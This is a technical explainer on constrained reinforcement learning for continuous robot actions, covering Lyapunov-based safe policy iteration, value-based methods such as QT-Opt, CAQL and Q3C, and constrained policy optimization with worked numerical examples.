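Jain and colleagues explain why a search over actions can get stuck at a poor local optimum even though neural network training, which also searches a landscape with many peaks and valleys, usually works. A network has so many parameters that there is often a way out of a poor optimum, but an action has only a few coordinates, and the task's reward fixes the shape of the landscape.

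The safety limit makes the greedy step harder, because it must now find the best permitted mix of actions. If risk is given a weight $\lambda$, as in the shortcut for discrete actions, each trial value of $\lambda$ requires a new search for the action with the highest $Q-\lambda Q_L$. The best mix still needs at most two actions, but for a robot with six motors that means finding 13 numbers in each state: six torques for each action and one probability.

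### Why a plain grid does not help

Each motor can be limited to a few levels, but the number of possible actions then grows exponentially with the number of motors. With ten levels per motor, the two-wheeled office robot has 100 actions. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six action dimensions, has $10^6$, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight, has $10^8$.

Chow and colleagues put the cost of solving the linear programs in one iteration at $O(|X||A|^2(|A|+2))$, where $|X|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With four moves, the part that depends on the actions is $16\times6=96$. The table scales up the 7 milliseconds per state that their solver needed in the grid world:

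| Robot | Actions | Cost per state, from the formula | Time per state, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world agent | 4 | 96 | 7 milliseconds |
| Office robot | 100 | about $10^6$ | over a minute |
| HalfCheetah | $10^6$ | about $10^{18}$ | 2.3 million years |
| Ant | $10^8$ | about $10^{24}$ | 2.3 trillion years |

These times overstate the problem because the formula is an upper bound for a general-purpose solver. Since the program has only one safety limit, searching for the multiplier $\lambda$ can solve it in a few dozen passes over the list of actions. The running time then grows in proportion to $|A|$ instead of its cube. But the algorithm must still evaluate both critics for every action at each greedy step. With 1,280 greedy steps per episode, that is 1.28 billion evaluations of each critic for HalfCheetah and 128 billion for Ant.

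Learning the values is just as hard. A DQN-style network has one output per action. With 32 units in the last hidden layer, as in the grid-world experiments, the final layer needs 128 weights for four actions, 32 million for HalfCheetah's grid and 3.2 billion for Ant's. Training also adjusts each action's weights using only the steps on which the robot took exactly that action. HalfCheetah's episodes last 200 steps, so trying each combination of torques just once, regardless of state, would take 5,000 episodes. A network that receives the action as an input can generalise between similar torques, but the algorithm then has to run it once for every action.

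And ten levels are still coarse, with each motor jumping by a ninth of its range. Doubling the number of levels multiplies the grid by 64 for HalfCheetah and by 256 for Ant. Three levels per motor would give 729 and 6,561 actions, which a computer can easily list, but the control would be jerky. (Methods that treat each motor separately can avoid the multiplication.)

### Averages over actions become integrals

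With continuous actions, $\pi(a|s)$ is a probability density and the greedy step in a state becomes

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\int \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\,da\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\,da\le\epsilon(s)$$

When $Q$ and $Q_L$ are neural networks, these integrals usually have no formula. In 2018, Chow and colleagues suggested using standard numerical rules, such as Simpson's, for one step of a continuous version of their method. Such rules evaluate the function at regularly spaced points, which again means a million points for HalfCheetah at ten per motor.

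Random sampling avoids this growth because its error depends on the number of samples and how much $Q_L$ varies, not directly on the number of motors. But the slack is often small, so the estimate must be precise. If the slack is 0.02 and $Q_L$ has a standard deviation of 1 across the actions the policy might take, estimating the average to within about 0.01 takes some 10,000 samples in each state.

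A policy that always takes the same action in a given state needs no integral. If the baseline's action is $a_B$, the limit becomes $Q_L(s,a)-Q_L(s,a_B)\le\epsilon(s)$, which takes two evaluations of $Q_L$ to check. The integrals are therefore a milder obstacle than the search, because they make the safety check noisy or slow but don't by themselves rule the method out.

### One limit for every state

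Each state has its own limit, regardless of how many actions there are. The 25 × 25 grid had 625 states and so 625 limits, while a robot with a real-valued position has infinitely many. Chow and colleagues observed in 2019 that having infinitely many limits makes the full problem intractable even when the number of actions is finite.

Because each state has a separate optimization problem, the value-based algorithms can solve only a sampled batch and use policy distillation for the other states.

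A policy-gradient method loses this separation. For HalfCheetah, Chow and colleagues used a policy network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, which has about 7,300 parameters for the average torques. The same parameters determine the action in every state, so a change that makes a robot move faster in an empty corridor may also make it move faster beside a desk. Infinitely many limits now apply to these shared parameters, and in this respect switching to policy gradients makes the problem harder.

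Requiring the worst state to meet its limit would cover all the others, but the maximum over states is not differentiable, and Chow and colleagues warn that it can make gradient descent unstable. Their parameter projection therefore uses the average over sampled states, which can miss a violation in an individual state. Suppose the slack is 0.02 everywhere, and an update raises the expected $Q_L$ by 0.10 in one state and lowers it by 0.08 in another. The mean change is 0.01, so the update passes, although the increase in the first state is five times the slack.

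The Lyapunov method created these many limits by splitting up a single budget. Chow and colleagues themselves call it "counter-intuitive" to impose infinitely many limits directly on the policy update when the original problem had one.

### Errors in the critics

A search over more actions is also more likely to find one whose value the critic has got wrong. Suppose that every action in a state has a true expected safety cost of 0.5, and that the safety critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest of four estimates is 0.40. The lowest of a hundred is 0.25, and the lowest of a million is 0.01. The chosen action then looks almost free of risk, although no action is safer than any other. (In a neural network, similar actions have similar errors, so a million grid points would have a smaller effect than this.)

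Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, express the same effect as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_d(s,a)+\text{noise}\big)\Big]\le\min_a Q_d(s,a)$$

Although the noise averages zero, the minimum of the noisy estimates comes out too low. The Bellman equation passes this low estimate back to earlier states, which then look safe as well.

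Estimates of return err in the opposite direction and are too high. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) describe this problem in *HOFLON*, for controllers that learn from the stored logs of chemical plants and paper machines. Maximising $Q$ over all actions means evaluating actions that no operator ever took, and the learned policy may choose one whose value is overestimated. Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ within a safety limit is subject to both errors.

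Errors in the safety critic are more dangerous than errors in the reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, while a safety critic that underestimates cost can lead to an unsafe policy. If the reward critic overrates every action by 10, the ranking doesn't change. The safety estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a budget.

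In the Lyapunov method, an error that is the same for all actions in a state cancels out of the local limit, because the limit only compares the new policy with the baseline, but the error can still do harm through the slack. An error on only one action does not cancel. In the three-action state from the earlier example, an estimate of 4 instead of 8 for the riskiest action would raise its permitted probability from 1/6 to 1/2, and the true average $Q_L$ would then be 5, above the limit of 3.

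Policy gradients do not solve this problem, because an actor trained on a critic's gradient is also pushed towards actions that the critic misjudges. Gao and colleagues examined two policy-gradient methods, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller. They compared the safety critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost across several tasks, which Gao and colleagues see as a key reason for the frequent violations during training. A robot that is still gathering data will eventually correct such an estimate, but it has to experience collisions to do so.

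The remedies deliberately raise the estimated cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several safety critics and estimates cost as their mean plus a multiple of their disagreement, but this permits fewer policies. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add an extra cost in similar states, with a correction to keep the estimate from rising too far. They report significantly fewer violations at comparable returns.

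### Which parts of the problem the switch solves

Chow and colleagues use policy gradients to handle the search and two projections to handle the integrals and the many limits. Lagrangian methods apply a single penalty weight to total safety cost, using the original budget in place of the separate limits.

| Obstacle | Response | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all actions | Small gradient steps from the current policy | The policy may settle on a lower peak |
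| Integrals over actions | Random samples, or a policy with one action per state | Sampling noise |
| One limit per state | Averaging over states, correcting each action, or one price for the whole budget | Safety holds only approximately |
| Critic errors | A more cautious safety critic, with or without policy gradients | Too much caution costs reward |

### What the switch gives up

Safe policy iteration's safety guarantee depends on solving the greedy step exactly. The policy-gradient versions replace the limits with linear approximations, and in some cases with averages. In 2019, Chow and colleagues described their method as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction". In the 2020 version they changed "guaranteeing" to "enforcing", and they state that their algorithms "have no provable safety guarantee" because of errors in the learned functions. The policy-gradient versions give up less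 than this suggests, since safe DQN and safe DPI had no strict guarantee either.

The switch also gives up the global search over actions. In a pendulum task with restricted actions, Jain and colleagues show a TD3 actor stuck at a local maximum at the end of training, although the critic assigns a higher value to a different action. To address this, they train several actors and use the proposed action with the highest critic value.

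Local steps tend to stay close to actions that the policy has recently tried, for which the critic has data, whereas a global search also covers actions without data. Staying close gives some protection against critic errors, but not much when the agent learns only from stored data. Durkin and colleagues warn that an actor can then drift towards actions with falsely high values.

Finally, the usual policies cannot mix two distant actions. Suppose the robot in front of the chair can turn left, at $-1$, or right, at $+1$. Left leads through a narrow gap that is quick but risky, and right leads around a wide detour. Any turn between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ hits the chair. The best permitted mix might be the gap with probability 1/6 and the detour with probability 5/6. A deterministic policy has to choose one of them. A Gaussian policy with the same mean and variance as the mix would hit the chair about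 35% of the time, because much of its probability lies between the two good actions. It could concentrate on the detour, but would then lose the reward from the gap.

The policies in Chow and colleagues' 2020 experiments were of this kind, with a learned mean and a fixed spread. More flexible policies can have several peaks. Diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, are one example, and Durkin and colleagues list several that learn from stored data.

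In theory, a deterministic policy need not do worse than a randomized one. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) proves that, for any policy in certain discounted problems, some deterministic policy has the same return and costs. The problems must be "atomless", which roughly means that no exact state has a positive probability of occurring. The office robot, for example, never reaches the doorway with exactly the same heading twice. It could take the hall whenever the fourth decimal of its heading is 0 or 1, and the corridor otherwise, which would send it through the hall on about one trip in five without any randomness in the policy.

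A neural network trained by gradient steps is unlikely to learn such a rule, because its output would have to jump back and forth between almost identical states. The rule would also break the Lyapunov limits, because the robot enters the hall with probability 1 whenever the heading points to it, while evenly spread slack allowed only about 0.002. The theorem applies to budgets for the whole run, and a policy can meet such a budget while breaking the local limits in many states.

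## Value-based methods adapted to continuous actions

A value-based method can find the best action without listing every one, either by giving $Q$ a shape whose peak is easy to locate or by running a search at each greedy step, which takes extra computation. Both approaches have worked on simulated robots, and the search has also worked on real robot arms. So continuous actions make the greedy step computationally demanding but still feasible. Most of these methods maximise reward alone, though, so they don't account for safety budgets.

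### Quadratic value functions

Chow and colleagues sketched a continuous version of their own method in an appendix to the 2018 paper. They borrowed the idea from normalised advantage functions (NAF), a form of Q-learning from 2016 in which $Q$ is a quadratic function of the action:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu(s))^\top P(s)\,(a-\mu(s))$$

A neural network outputs $V$, $\mu$ and the positive definite matrix $P$. In each state, $Q$ is then a smooth function of the action with a single peak at $\mu(s)$, so finding the greedy action requires no search.

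With a safety limit, both $Q$ and the Lyapunov action-value $Q_L$ have to be quadratic. Chow and colleagues expand each of them to second order around an action $\mu$, which gives gradients $g$ and $g_L$ and curvature matrices $H$ and $H_L$. They keep the bonus for randomness from the discrete case, where the solution was proportional to $\exp((Q-\lambda Q_L)/\tau)$. The exponent is now quadratic in the action, so the policy is a Gaussian with

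$$\text{mean}=\mu+(\lambda H_L-H)^{-1}(g-\lambda g_L),\qquad \text{covariance}=\tau\,(\lambda H_L-H)^{-1}$$

(The appendix has a minus sign in front of $\mu$, apparently a slip.)

The remaining step is to find the multiplier $\lambda$ at which the policy's average $Q_L$ equals the limit. Chow and colleagues propose computing this average by numerical integration. But if $Q_L$ is quadratic and the actions are unbounded, the average equals the value of $Q_L$ at the mean action plus half the trace of the product of $H_L$ and the covariance.

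Suppose a robot chooses a speed $a$, with $Q=-(a-1)^2$, $Q_L=a^2$, $\tau=0.2$ and a limit of 0.3 on the average $Q_L$. The policy then has mean $1/(1+\lambda)$ and variance $0.1/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0$ the average $Q_L$ is $1+0.1=1.1$, which is above the limit. At $\lambda=1$ it is $0.25+0.05=0.3$, which meets the limit, and the robot's average speed falls from 1 to 0.5.

A quadratic cannot have two peaks. For the robot facing a chair, a quadratic fitted to both good turns may peak between them, at the action that leads to the chair. A quadratic expansion around that action curves upwards, so the Gaussian doesn't exist. The safety term can cause the same failure. If risk is highest straight ahead and falls off to both sides, $H_L$ is negative, and raising $\lambda$ eventually makes $\lambda H_L-H$ negative as well, so the formula fails when the robot needs to weight risk heavily.

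Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these forms are "more restrictive than the general function approximations". Their experiments used only the four grid moves, so they never tested the extension.

### Searching by sampling

If $Q$ is an ordinary neural network, an algorithm can search for the best action by comparing $Q$ for different candidate actions. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to train robot arms to pick up objects from camera images. Each action consists of eight numbers. Three move the gripper, two rotate it, and the other three open it, close it or end the attempt.

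The greedy step uses the cross-entropy method. The algorithm draws 64 random actions, evaluates $Q$ for each and fits a Gaussian to the best six. It then draws 64 more actions from that Gaussian and evaluates those. The two rounds take 128 evaluations, while a grid with ten levels for each of the five movement and rotation components alone would take 100,000.

Seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in several weeks, and the trained system succeeded in 96% of its attempts on objects that were not used in training. Kalashnikov and colleagues considered methods that train an actor but thought them too unstable for a project of this size. They also rejected value functions with a single peak, because in grasping $Q$ may be high for movements towards either of two objects and low for movements towards the gap between them.

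The search took a lot of computing power, with 1,000 parallel jobs running it to compute training targets. It is also less dependable with more motors, since Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method as only moderately robust to local optima, and only in low-dimensional problems. Its Gaussian also has only one peak, so if the best six samples lie on both sides of the chair, the second round centres on the chair.

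The reward in these experiments was 1 for a successful grasp, minus 0.05 for each step, with no separate safety cost. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) builds on the same search and learns a distribution of values, so the robot can take risk into account.

Sampling would also work quite well with the Lyapunov method. The sampled actions form a finite list, so safe DQN's linear program could find the best permitted mix of them, including a mix of left and right turns. But the search would have to keep some low-risk actions, because the cross-entropy method concentrates on actions with the highest $Q$.

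### Searching exactly

Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *CAQL*, showed that the search can even be exact. Their $Q$ is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $z=\max(0,x)$, so it is either off or passes $x$ through unchanged. They give each unit a switch $\zeta$, equal to 0 or 1, and impose four linear inequalities:

$$z\ge x,\qquad z\ge0,\qquad z\le x-M^-(1-\zeta),\qquad z\le M^+\zeta$$

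Here $M^-$ and $M^+$ are the lowest and highest values that $x$ can take. If $\zeta=1$, the first and third inequalities force $z=x$. If $\zeta=0$, the second and fourth force $z=0$. Writing these inequalities for every unit turns the greedy step into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver can then find the action with the highest $Q$ and prove that no other action has a higher $Q$.

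The networks had 32 and 16 units in their two hidden layers. In the worst case the solver would have to try all $2^{48}$ settings of the switches, about 280 trillion, but it can rule out most of them without trying them. Ryu and colleagues measured these median times for one greedy step:

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy method | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
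| Hopper | 3 | 0.09 ms | 0.38 ms | 84 ms |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.09 ms | 0.30 ms | 263 ms |
| Ant | 8 | 0.11 ms | 0.34 ms | 88 ms |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.14 ms | 0.64 ms | 71 ms |

The running time of the exact search depends mainly on the network, and it is no longer for Humanoid's 17 action dimensions than for Hopper's three. A grid with ten levels per dimension would grow from 1,000 actions for Hopper to $10^{17}$ for Humanoid. The exact search is still slow, at 263 milliseconds per state on HalfCheetah. Each training step used 64 states, so solving them one after another would take 17 seconds per step and over three months for all 500,000 steps. Ryu and colleagues shortened the search by accepting rough answers early in training, when $Q$ was inaccurate anyway.

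The CAQL paper compared its method with DDPG, TD3 and SAC on 14 versions of six tasks, most of them with a narrower range of torques than usual. The best of three CAQL variants (exact search, gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method) scored highest on 11 of the 14. Choosing the best of three favours CAQL, and some margins were tiny. On one version of Walker2D, CAQL scored 285.6 and SAC 284.0, with standard deviations of around 100.

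A more exact search for the best action did not always lead to higher scores. On Hopper with half the usual torque range, the exact search scored 412, while gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method scored about 342. On Humanoid with a range of ±0.25, the exact search scored 460 and gradient ascent scored 623. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small network could not represent $Q$ accurately in the harder tasks, so finding its exact maximum hindered learning. This is again the problem of critic errors, which an exact search makes worse. They used gradient ascent for tests with larger networks and full-length episodes.

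The same program could include a safety limit. If the safety critic were also a ReLU network, its units would get their own switches, and one more inequality would require $Q_L(s,a)$ to stay below the limit. The solver would then return the best single action that meets the limit. Ryu and colleagues did not try this. Their "action constraints" are the narrower torque ranges, which restrict each motor separately and do not limit total safety cost.

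### Choosing each motor's setting separately

A grid becomes manageable if the algorithm doesn't have to consider the motors jointly. Decoupled Q-networks (DecQN), from 2022, give each of the $d$ action dimensions its own set of outputs and average them:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}Q_i(s,a_i)$$

The average is highest when every term is highest, so the agent can choose the best level for each motor separately. With ten levels per motor, HalfCheetah needs 60 outputs instead of a million and Ant needs 80 instead of 100 million.

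The drawback is that one motor's best level can't depend on what the others do. Suppose that each wheel of the office robot can run fast or slow. In front of the chair, different speeds steer around it (a value of 1) and equal speeds hit it (a value of −1). If all four combinations are equally common in the data, each wheel's fast and slow settings both average zero. The best fit of this form is then zero everywhere, so it gives steering around the chair the same value as hitting it. A safety critic with this structure would have the same problem. Where the motors' risks do roughly add up, the structure would help, because for a given $\lambda$ the robot could choose each motor's level separately, taking the one with the highest return minus $\lambda$ times the risk.

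DecQN usually works with two or three levels per motor, such as full reverse, stop and full forward. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) starts with three levels and grows to as many as nine, adding levels next to those with high values and removing those with low ones. SGQN had the highest average return on four of eight simulated tasks, which had 2 to 12 action dimensions and mostly seven runs each. On a four-legged walking task with 12 dimensions, it scored 924 out of a possible 1,000, while the best method from other researchers, the policy-gradient method Bang-Bang MPO, scored 812. On a running task, Bang-Bang MPO scored higher, 738 to 713. The comparison did not include TD3 or SAC.

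Nooranbakht and colleagues then found that selective growth was not responsible. The values of a motor's nine levels differed by only about 1 to 3%, so the growth rule added every level, and adding them indiscriminately gave almost identical returns. Starting with few levels did matter. When training began with all nine, some runs failed, which lowered the average on the four-legged task from 927 to 818. SGQN's advantage over an earlier method with uniform growth may instead come from making eight times as many network updates per step of experience.

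### Control points

Q3C, the method in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, allows $Q$ to have many peaks and still finds the highest one without a search. In each state, a network proposes $N$ actions $\hat a_i$, called control points, and a second network gives each a value $\hat Q_i$. The value of any other action is a weighted average of these:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat Q_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{|a-\hat a_i|^2+c_i\,(\hat Q_{\max}-\hat Q_i)}$$

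Here $\hat Q_{\max}$ is the highest control-point value and $c_i\ge0$ controls the smoothing. Because $Q$ is a weighted average of the control-point values with positive weights, it never exceeds $\hat Q_{\max}$. At the best control point, both parts of the denominator are zero, so that point's weight grows without limit and $Q$ equals $\hat Q_{\max}$. The greedy step therefore only has to compare the $N$ control-point values.

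For the robot in front of the chair, let the control points be $-1$ (left), 0 (straight on) and 1 (right), with values 5, −10 and 4, and let $c_i=0.01$. The formula gives 5 for the left turn, about −6.7 for straight on and 3.9 for the right turn. The maximum is exact, but smoothing pulls the other values towards their neighbours. This does little harm when only the best action matters, but it could be dangerous in a safety critic, because the algorithm also has to compare the risk of other actions with a limit.

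The idea dates from 1993 and had performed poorly with deep networks. The Q3C researchers made it work with several changes, including a penalty that keeps the control points apart and a rule that only the points with the largest weights count. Most tasks needed 20 to 30 points, and 70 were enough for a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions, where Q3C matched TD3. These are average final returns over ten runs, with standard deviations:

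| Task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 ± 888 | 501 ± 241 | 3,206 ± 407 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 ± 560 | 2,180 ± 1,035 | 3,977 ± 880 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 3,532 ± 803 | 9,469 ± 949 |
| Ant | 5,168 ± 673 | −18 ± 0.3 | 3,698 ± 1,315 |
| Restricted pendulum | 783 ± 349 | 910 ± 120 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 462 ± 389 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |
| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,867 ± 1,488 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |

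On the standard tasks, Q3C performs close to TD3 except on Walker2d and Ant, where its return is 17% and 28% lower. It also beats or matches the two other value-based methods in the comparison on nearly every task. NAF does badly on the standard tasks, as one would expect because its Q-function can have only one peak over the actions in each state.

In the three restricted tasks, only actions inside certain regions have an effect, which gives $Q$ several peaks. Q3C beats TD3 on all three, although the scores vary widely between runs. Surprisingly, NAF has the highest average on restricted HalfCheetah. TD3 never reached a return of 4,000 on that task, but PPO and SAC, which are also policy-gradient methods, did so in one hour and 6.6 hours of computing. Q3C took four hours.

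### From restricted actions to a safety budget

The Q3C paper calls these "constrained action spaces", but this kind of constraint differs from a safety budget. It determines which actions are valid, regardless of what happens later, so a robot could use only valid actions and still hit a chair on every trip. A safety budget can permit a risky action if the robot takes it rarely enough.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, come closer to a budget, though with discrete actions. They restrict the maximum in the Q-learning update to a safe set $S_C$:

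$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'\in S_C(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Training without the restriction and blocking unsafe actions afterwards can give a lower reward than including the restriction in the update. In their example, the first branch leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state or 1 by a safe path, and the second leads safely to a reward of 2. An agent trained without the restriction enters the first branch for the 3. If a filter then blocks the unsafe state, the agent gets only 1. With the restriction in the update, the agent values the first branch at only 1, so it takes the second and gets 2.

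The safe set can also depend on future cost. A critic estimates the total undiscounted cost over the next $H$ steps, and the set contains only actions whose estimate is within a limit. Kalweit and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that could keep its lane, move left or move right. The limit was two expected lane changes in the next five steps (ten seconds). Their agent was the only one to satisfy all constraints at every step, and it drove close to the desired speed. An agent with a filter but no restriction during training never changed lane.

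However, a limit on the next ten seconds doesn't cap the total, since two lane changes every ten seconds add up to 12 a minute for as long as the drive lasts. Extending the window to the whole trip would not fully solve this, because the critic evaluates the policy as it was before the update. Suppose the limit is one collision and the current policy has none. In each of ten states, a shortcut that causes one collision looks permitted if the robot goes back to its old behaviour afterwards, but the updated policy may take all ten shortcuts. The Lyapunov method avoids this because it divides one budget of slack among all the states.

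| Method | Actions | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic extension of safe DQN | Continuous | Budget for the whole run (not tested) |
| QT-Opt | Continuous | None |
| CAQL | Continuous | Narrower torque ranges |
| SGQN | Up to nine levels per motor | None |
| Q3C | Continuous | Some actions have no effect |
| Constrained Q-learning | Three choices | Expected cost over the next few steps |

Of these six methods, only the quadratic extension combines continuous actions with a budget for the whole run. While a chemical plant or paper machine is running, a related controller by Durkin and colleagues maximises a learned $Q$ minus penalties for unfamiliar actions and abrupt changes. These penalties discourage risky behaviour but don't guarantee any particular total cost.

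Combining these methods with safe DQN looks feasible. Q3C's control points, like QT-Opt's samples, are a short list of actions, and safe DQN's linear program could find the best permitted probabilities for choosing among them. With 20 control points the program would be small, and it could randomize between a left and a right turn without choosing actions in between, which a Gaussian policy cannot do. However, Q3C only guarantees that the list contains the action with the highest $Q$, so the best permitted actions might be missing. The algorithm would also need a separate safety critic to check the limit, and would still be subject to that critic's errors.

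Such a method would probably end up with an actor as well. Safe DQN already trains a policy network to imitate the solutions of its linear programs, and Ryu and colleagues gathered their data with a network trained to reproduce the results of their search. Both actors learn from the results of a search over actions, whereas a policy-gradient method adjusts its actor in small steps toward higher return.

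## Constraining the update of the policy's parameters

A policy-gradient method improves its policy in small steps, so it can stay within a safety budget by restricting each step. Before changing the parameters, the algorithm estimates how much the change would raise the expected safety cost, and it only makes changes that keep the estimate within the budget. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, works this way. Chow and colleagues derive their parameter projection from the Lyapunov limits instead, but when the slack is constant, their constraint is the same as CPO's.

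### Estimating the cost of a policy before running it

Suppose the office robot has gathered data with its current policy $\pi$. The exact difference in safety cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current one is

$$D(\pi')-D(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_d^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $A_d^\pi(s,a)$ is the cost advantage, the extra safety cost of action $a$ compared with the current policy's usual behaviour in state $s$. The robot would have to drive with the new policy to sample $p_{\pi'}$, the distribution of states that policy will visit. Achiam and colleagues therefore replace $p_{\pi'}$ with $p_\pi$, for which the robot already has data. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, is correct to first order in the change of parameters.

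The surrogate is inaccurate when several changes compound. Suppose the current policy enters the crowded hall on one trip in ten and has one collision per crossing, so its cost is 0.1 (ignoring discounting). A new policy enters on two trips in ten and also drives faster there, with two collisions per crossing, so its true cost is 0.4. The surrogate adds 0.1 for the extra crossings and 0.1 for faster driving on the old ones, which gives 0.3, but it omits the faster driving on the extra crossings. With a budget of 0.3, this update would pass the surrogate constraint even though its true cost is over budget.

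Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error:

$$D(\pi')\le D(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_d^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)(s)\big]$$

The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. It is unrelated to the slack $\epsilon(s)$. The last term grows with the average distance between the two policies over the states in the data. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest distance in any state, which is much harder to estimate from samples. A corresponding lower bound holds for the return.

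### The trust region and its guarantee

An algorithm could use the full bound as its constraint. Every policy would then stay within the budget, provided the first one did, and the return would never fall. But when the discount factor is close to 1, the last term is so large that the algorithm could take only tiny steps. CPO drops that term and limits the size of the step instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_d^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d_0,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

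$\bar D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over states. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Without the safety constraint, this is TRPO's update.

A cap of $\delta$ on the average KL divergence keeps the average total variation distance below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Substituting this into the bound gives CPO's worst case:

$$D(\pi_{k+1})\le d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

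With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is useless once $\epsilon_C$ reaches about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

The trust region is fairly tight. For a Gaussian policy with one action dimension and a fixed spread, $\delta=0.01$ lets the mean action move by about 0.14 standard deviations in a typical state. The permitted excess is large because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. This factor allows for the worst case, where a slight change in behaviour leads the robot into different states for the rest of the run. To reduce the permitted excess to 1 with $\epsilon_C=0.1$, $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller.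 CPO's safety in practice therefore depends on how accurate the surrogate is for small steps, which can't be determined from the theorem.

### Computing one update

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version of the problem. Let $x=\theta-\theta_k$ be the change in parameters. The algorithm approximates the return and the safety cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic:

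$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the estimated return and $b$ that of the estimated safety cost. The number $c=D(\pi_k)-d_0$ is the current excess over the budget, negative if the policy is within it, and $H$ is the curvature of the KL divergence. When both constraints bind, the solution is

$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

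The multiplier $\nu$ sets how strongly the update penalizes safety cost, and $\lambda$ scales the step to fit the trust region. When there is only one safety budget, a formula gives both values. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too large to invert directly, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with vectors.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1 ($\delta=0.5$). Let $g=(3,4)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=-0.2$, so the safety cost can rise by at most 0.2. Without this limit, the best step is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which raises the estimated return by 5 and the safety cost by 0.8. Shortening that step to a quarter of its length would satisfy the limit but raise the return by only 1.25. CPO instead changes the step's direction, to $(0.98,\,0.2)$, which raises the return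 by 3.74 and the safety cost by exactly 0.2. The multiplier $\nu$ is about 3.4. CPO recomputes $\nu$ at every update, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust its value from the previous update, so it can lag behind the correct value.

Because this step solves an approximate problem, CPO then runs a line search. It uses the recorded data to check the step against the original surrogate and the KL limit, and shortens the step until it satisfies both. The line search needs no new driving, but it can't reveal an error in the surrogate. In the example with the hall, it would accept the update that costs 0.4.

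A policy may therefore end up over the budget. If the excess is small, the same optimisation corrects it. With $c=0.5$, the step $(0.87,\,-0.5)$ removes the excess and still gains 0.6 in return. With $c=1.5$, no step in the trust region is enough, and CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores the return:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

In the example this is $(0,\,-1)$. It lowers the excess to 0.5 and the estimated return by 4.

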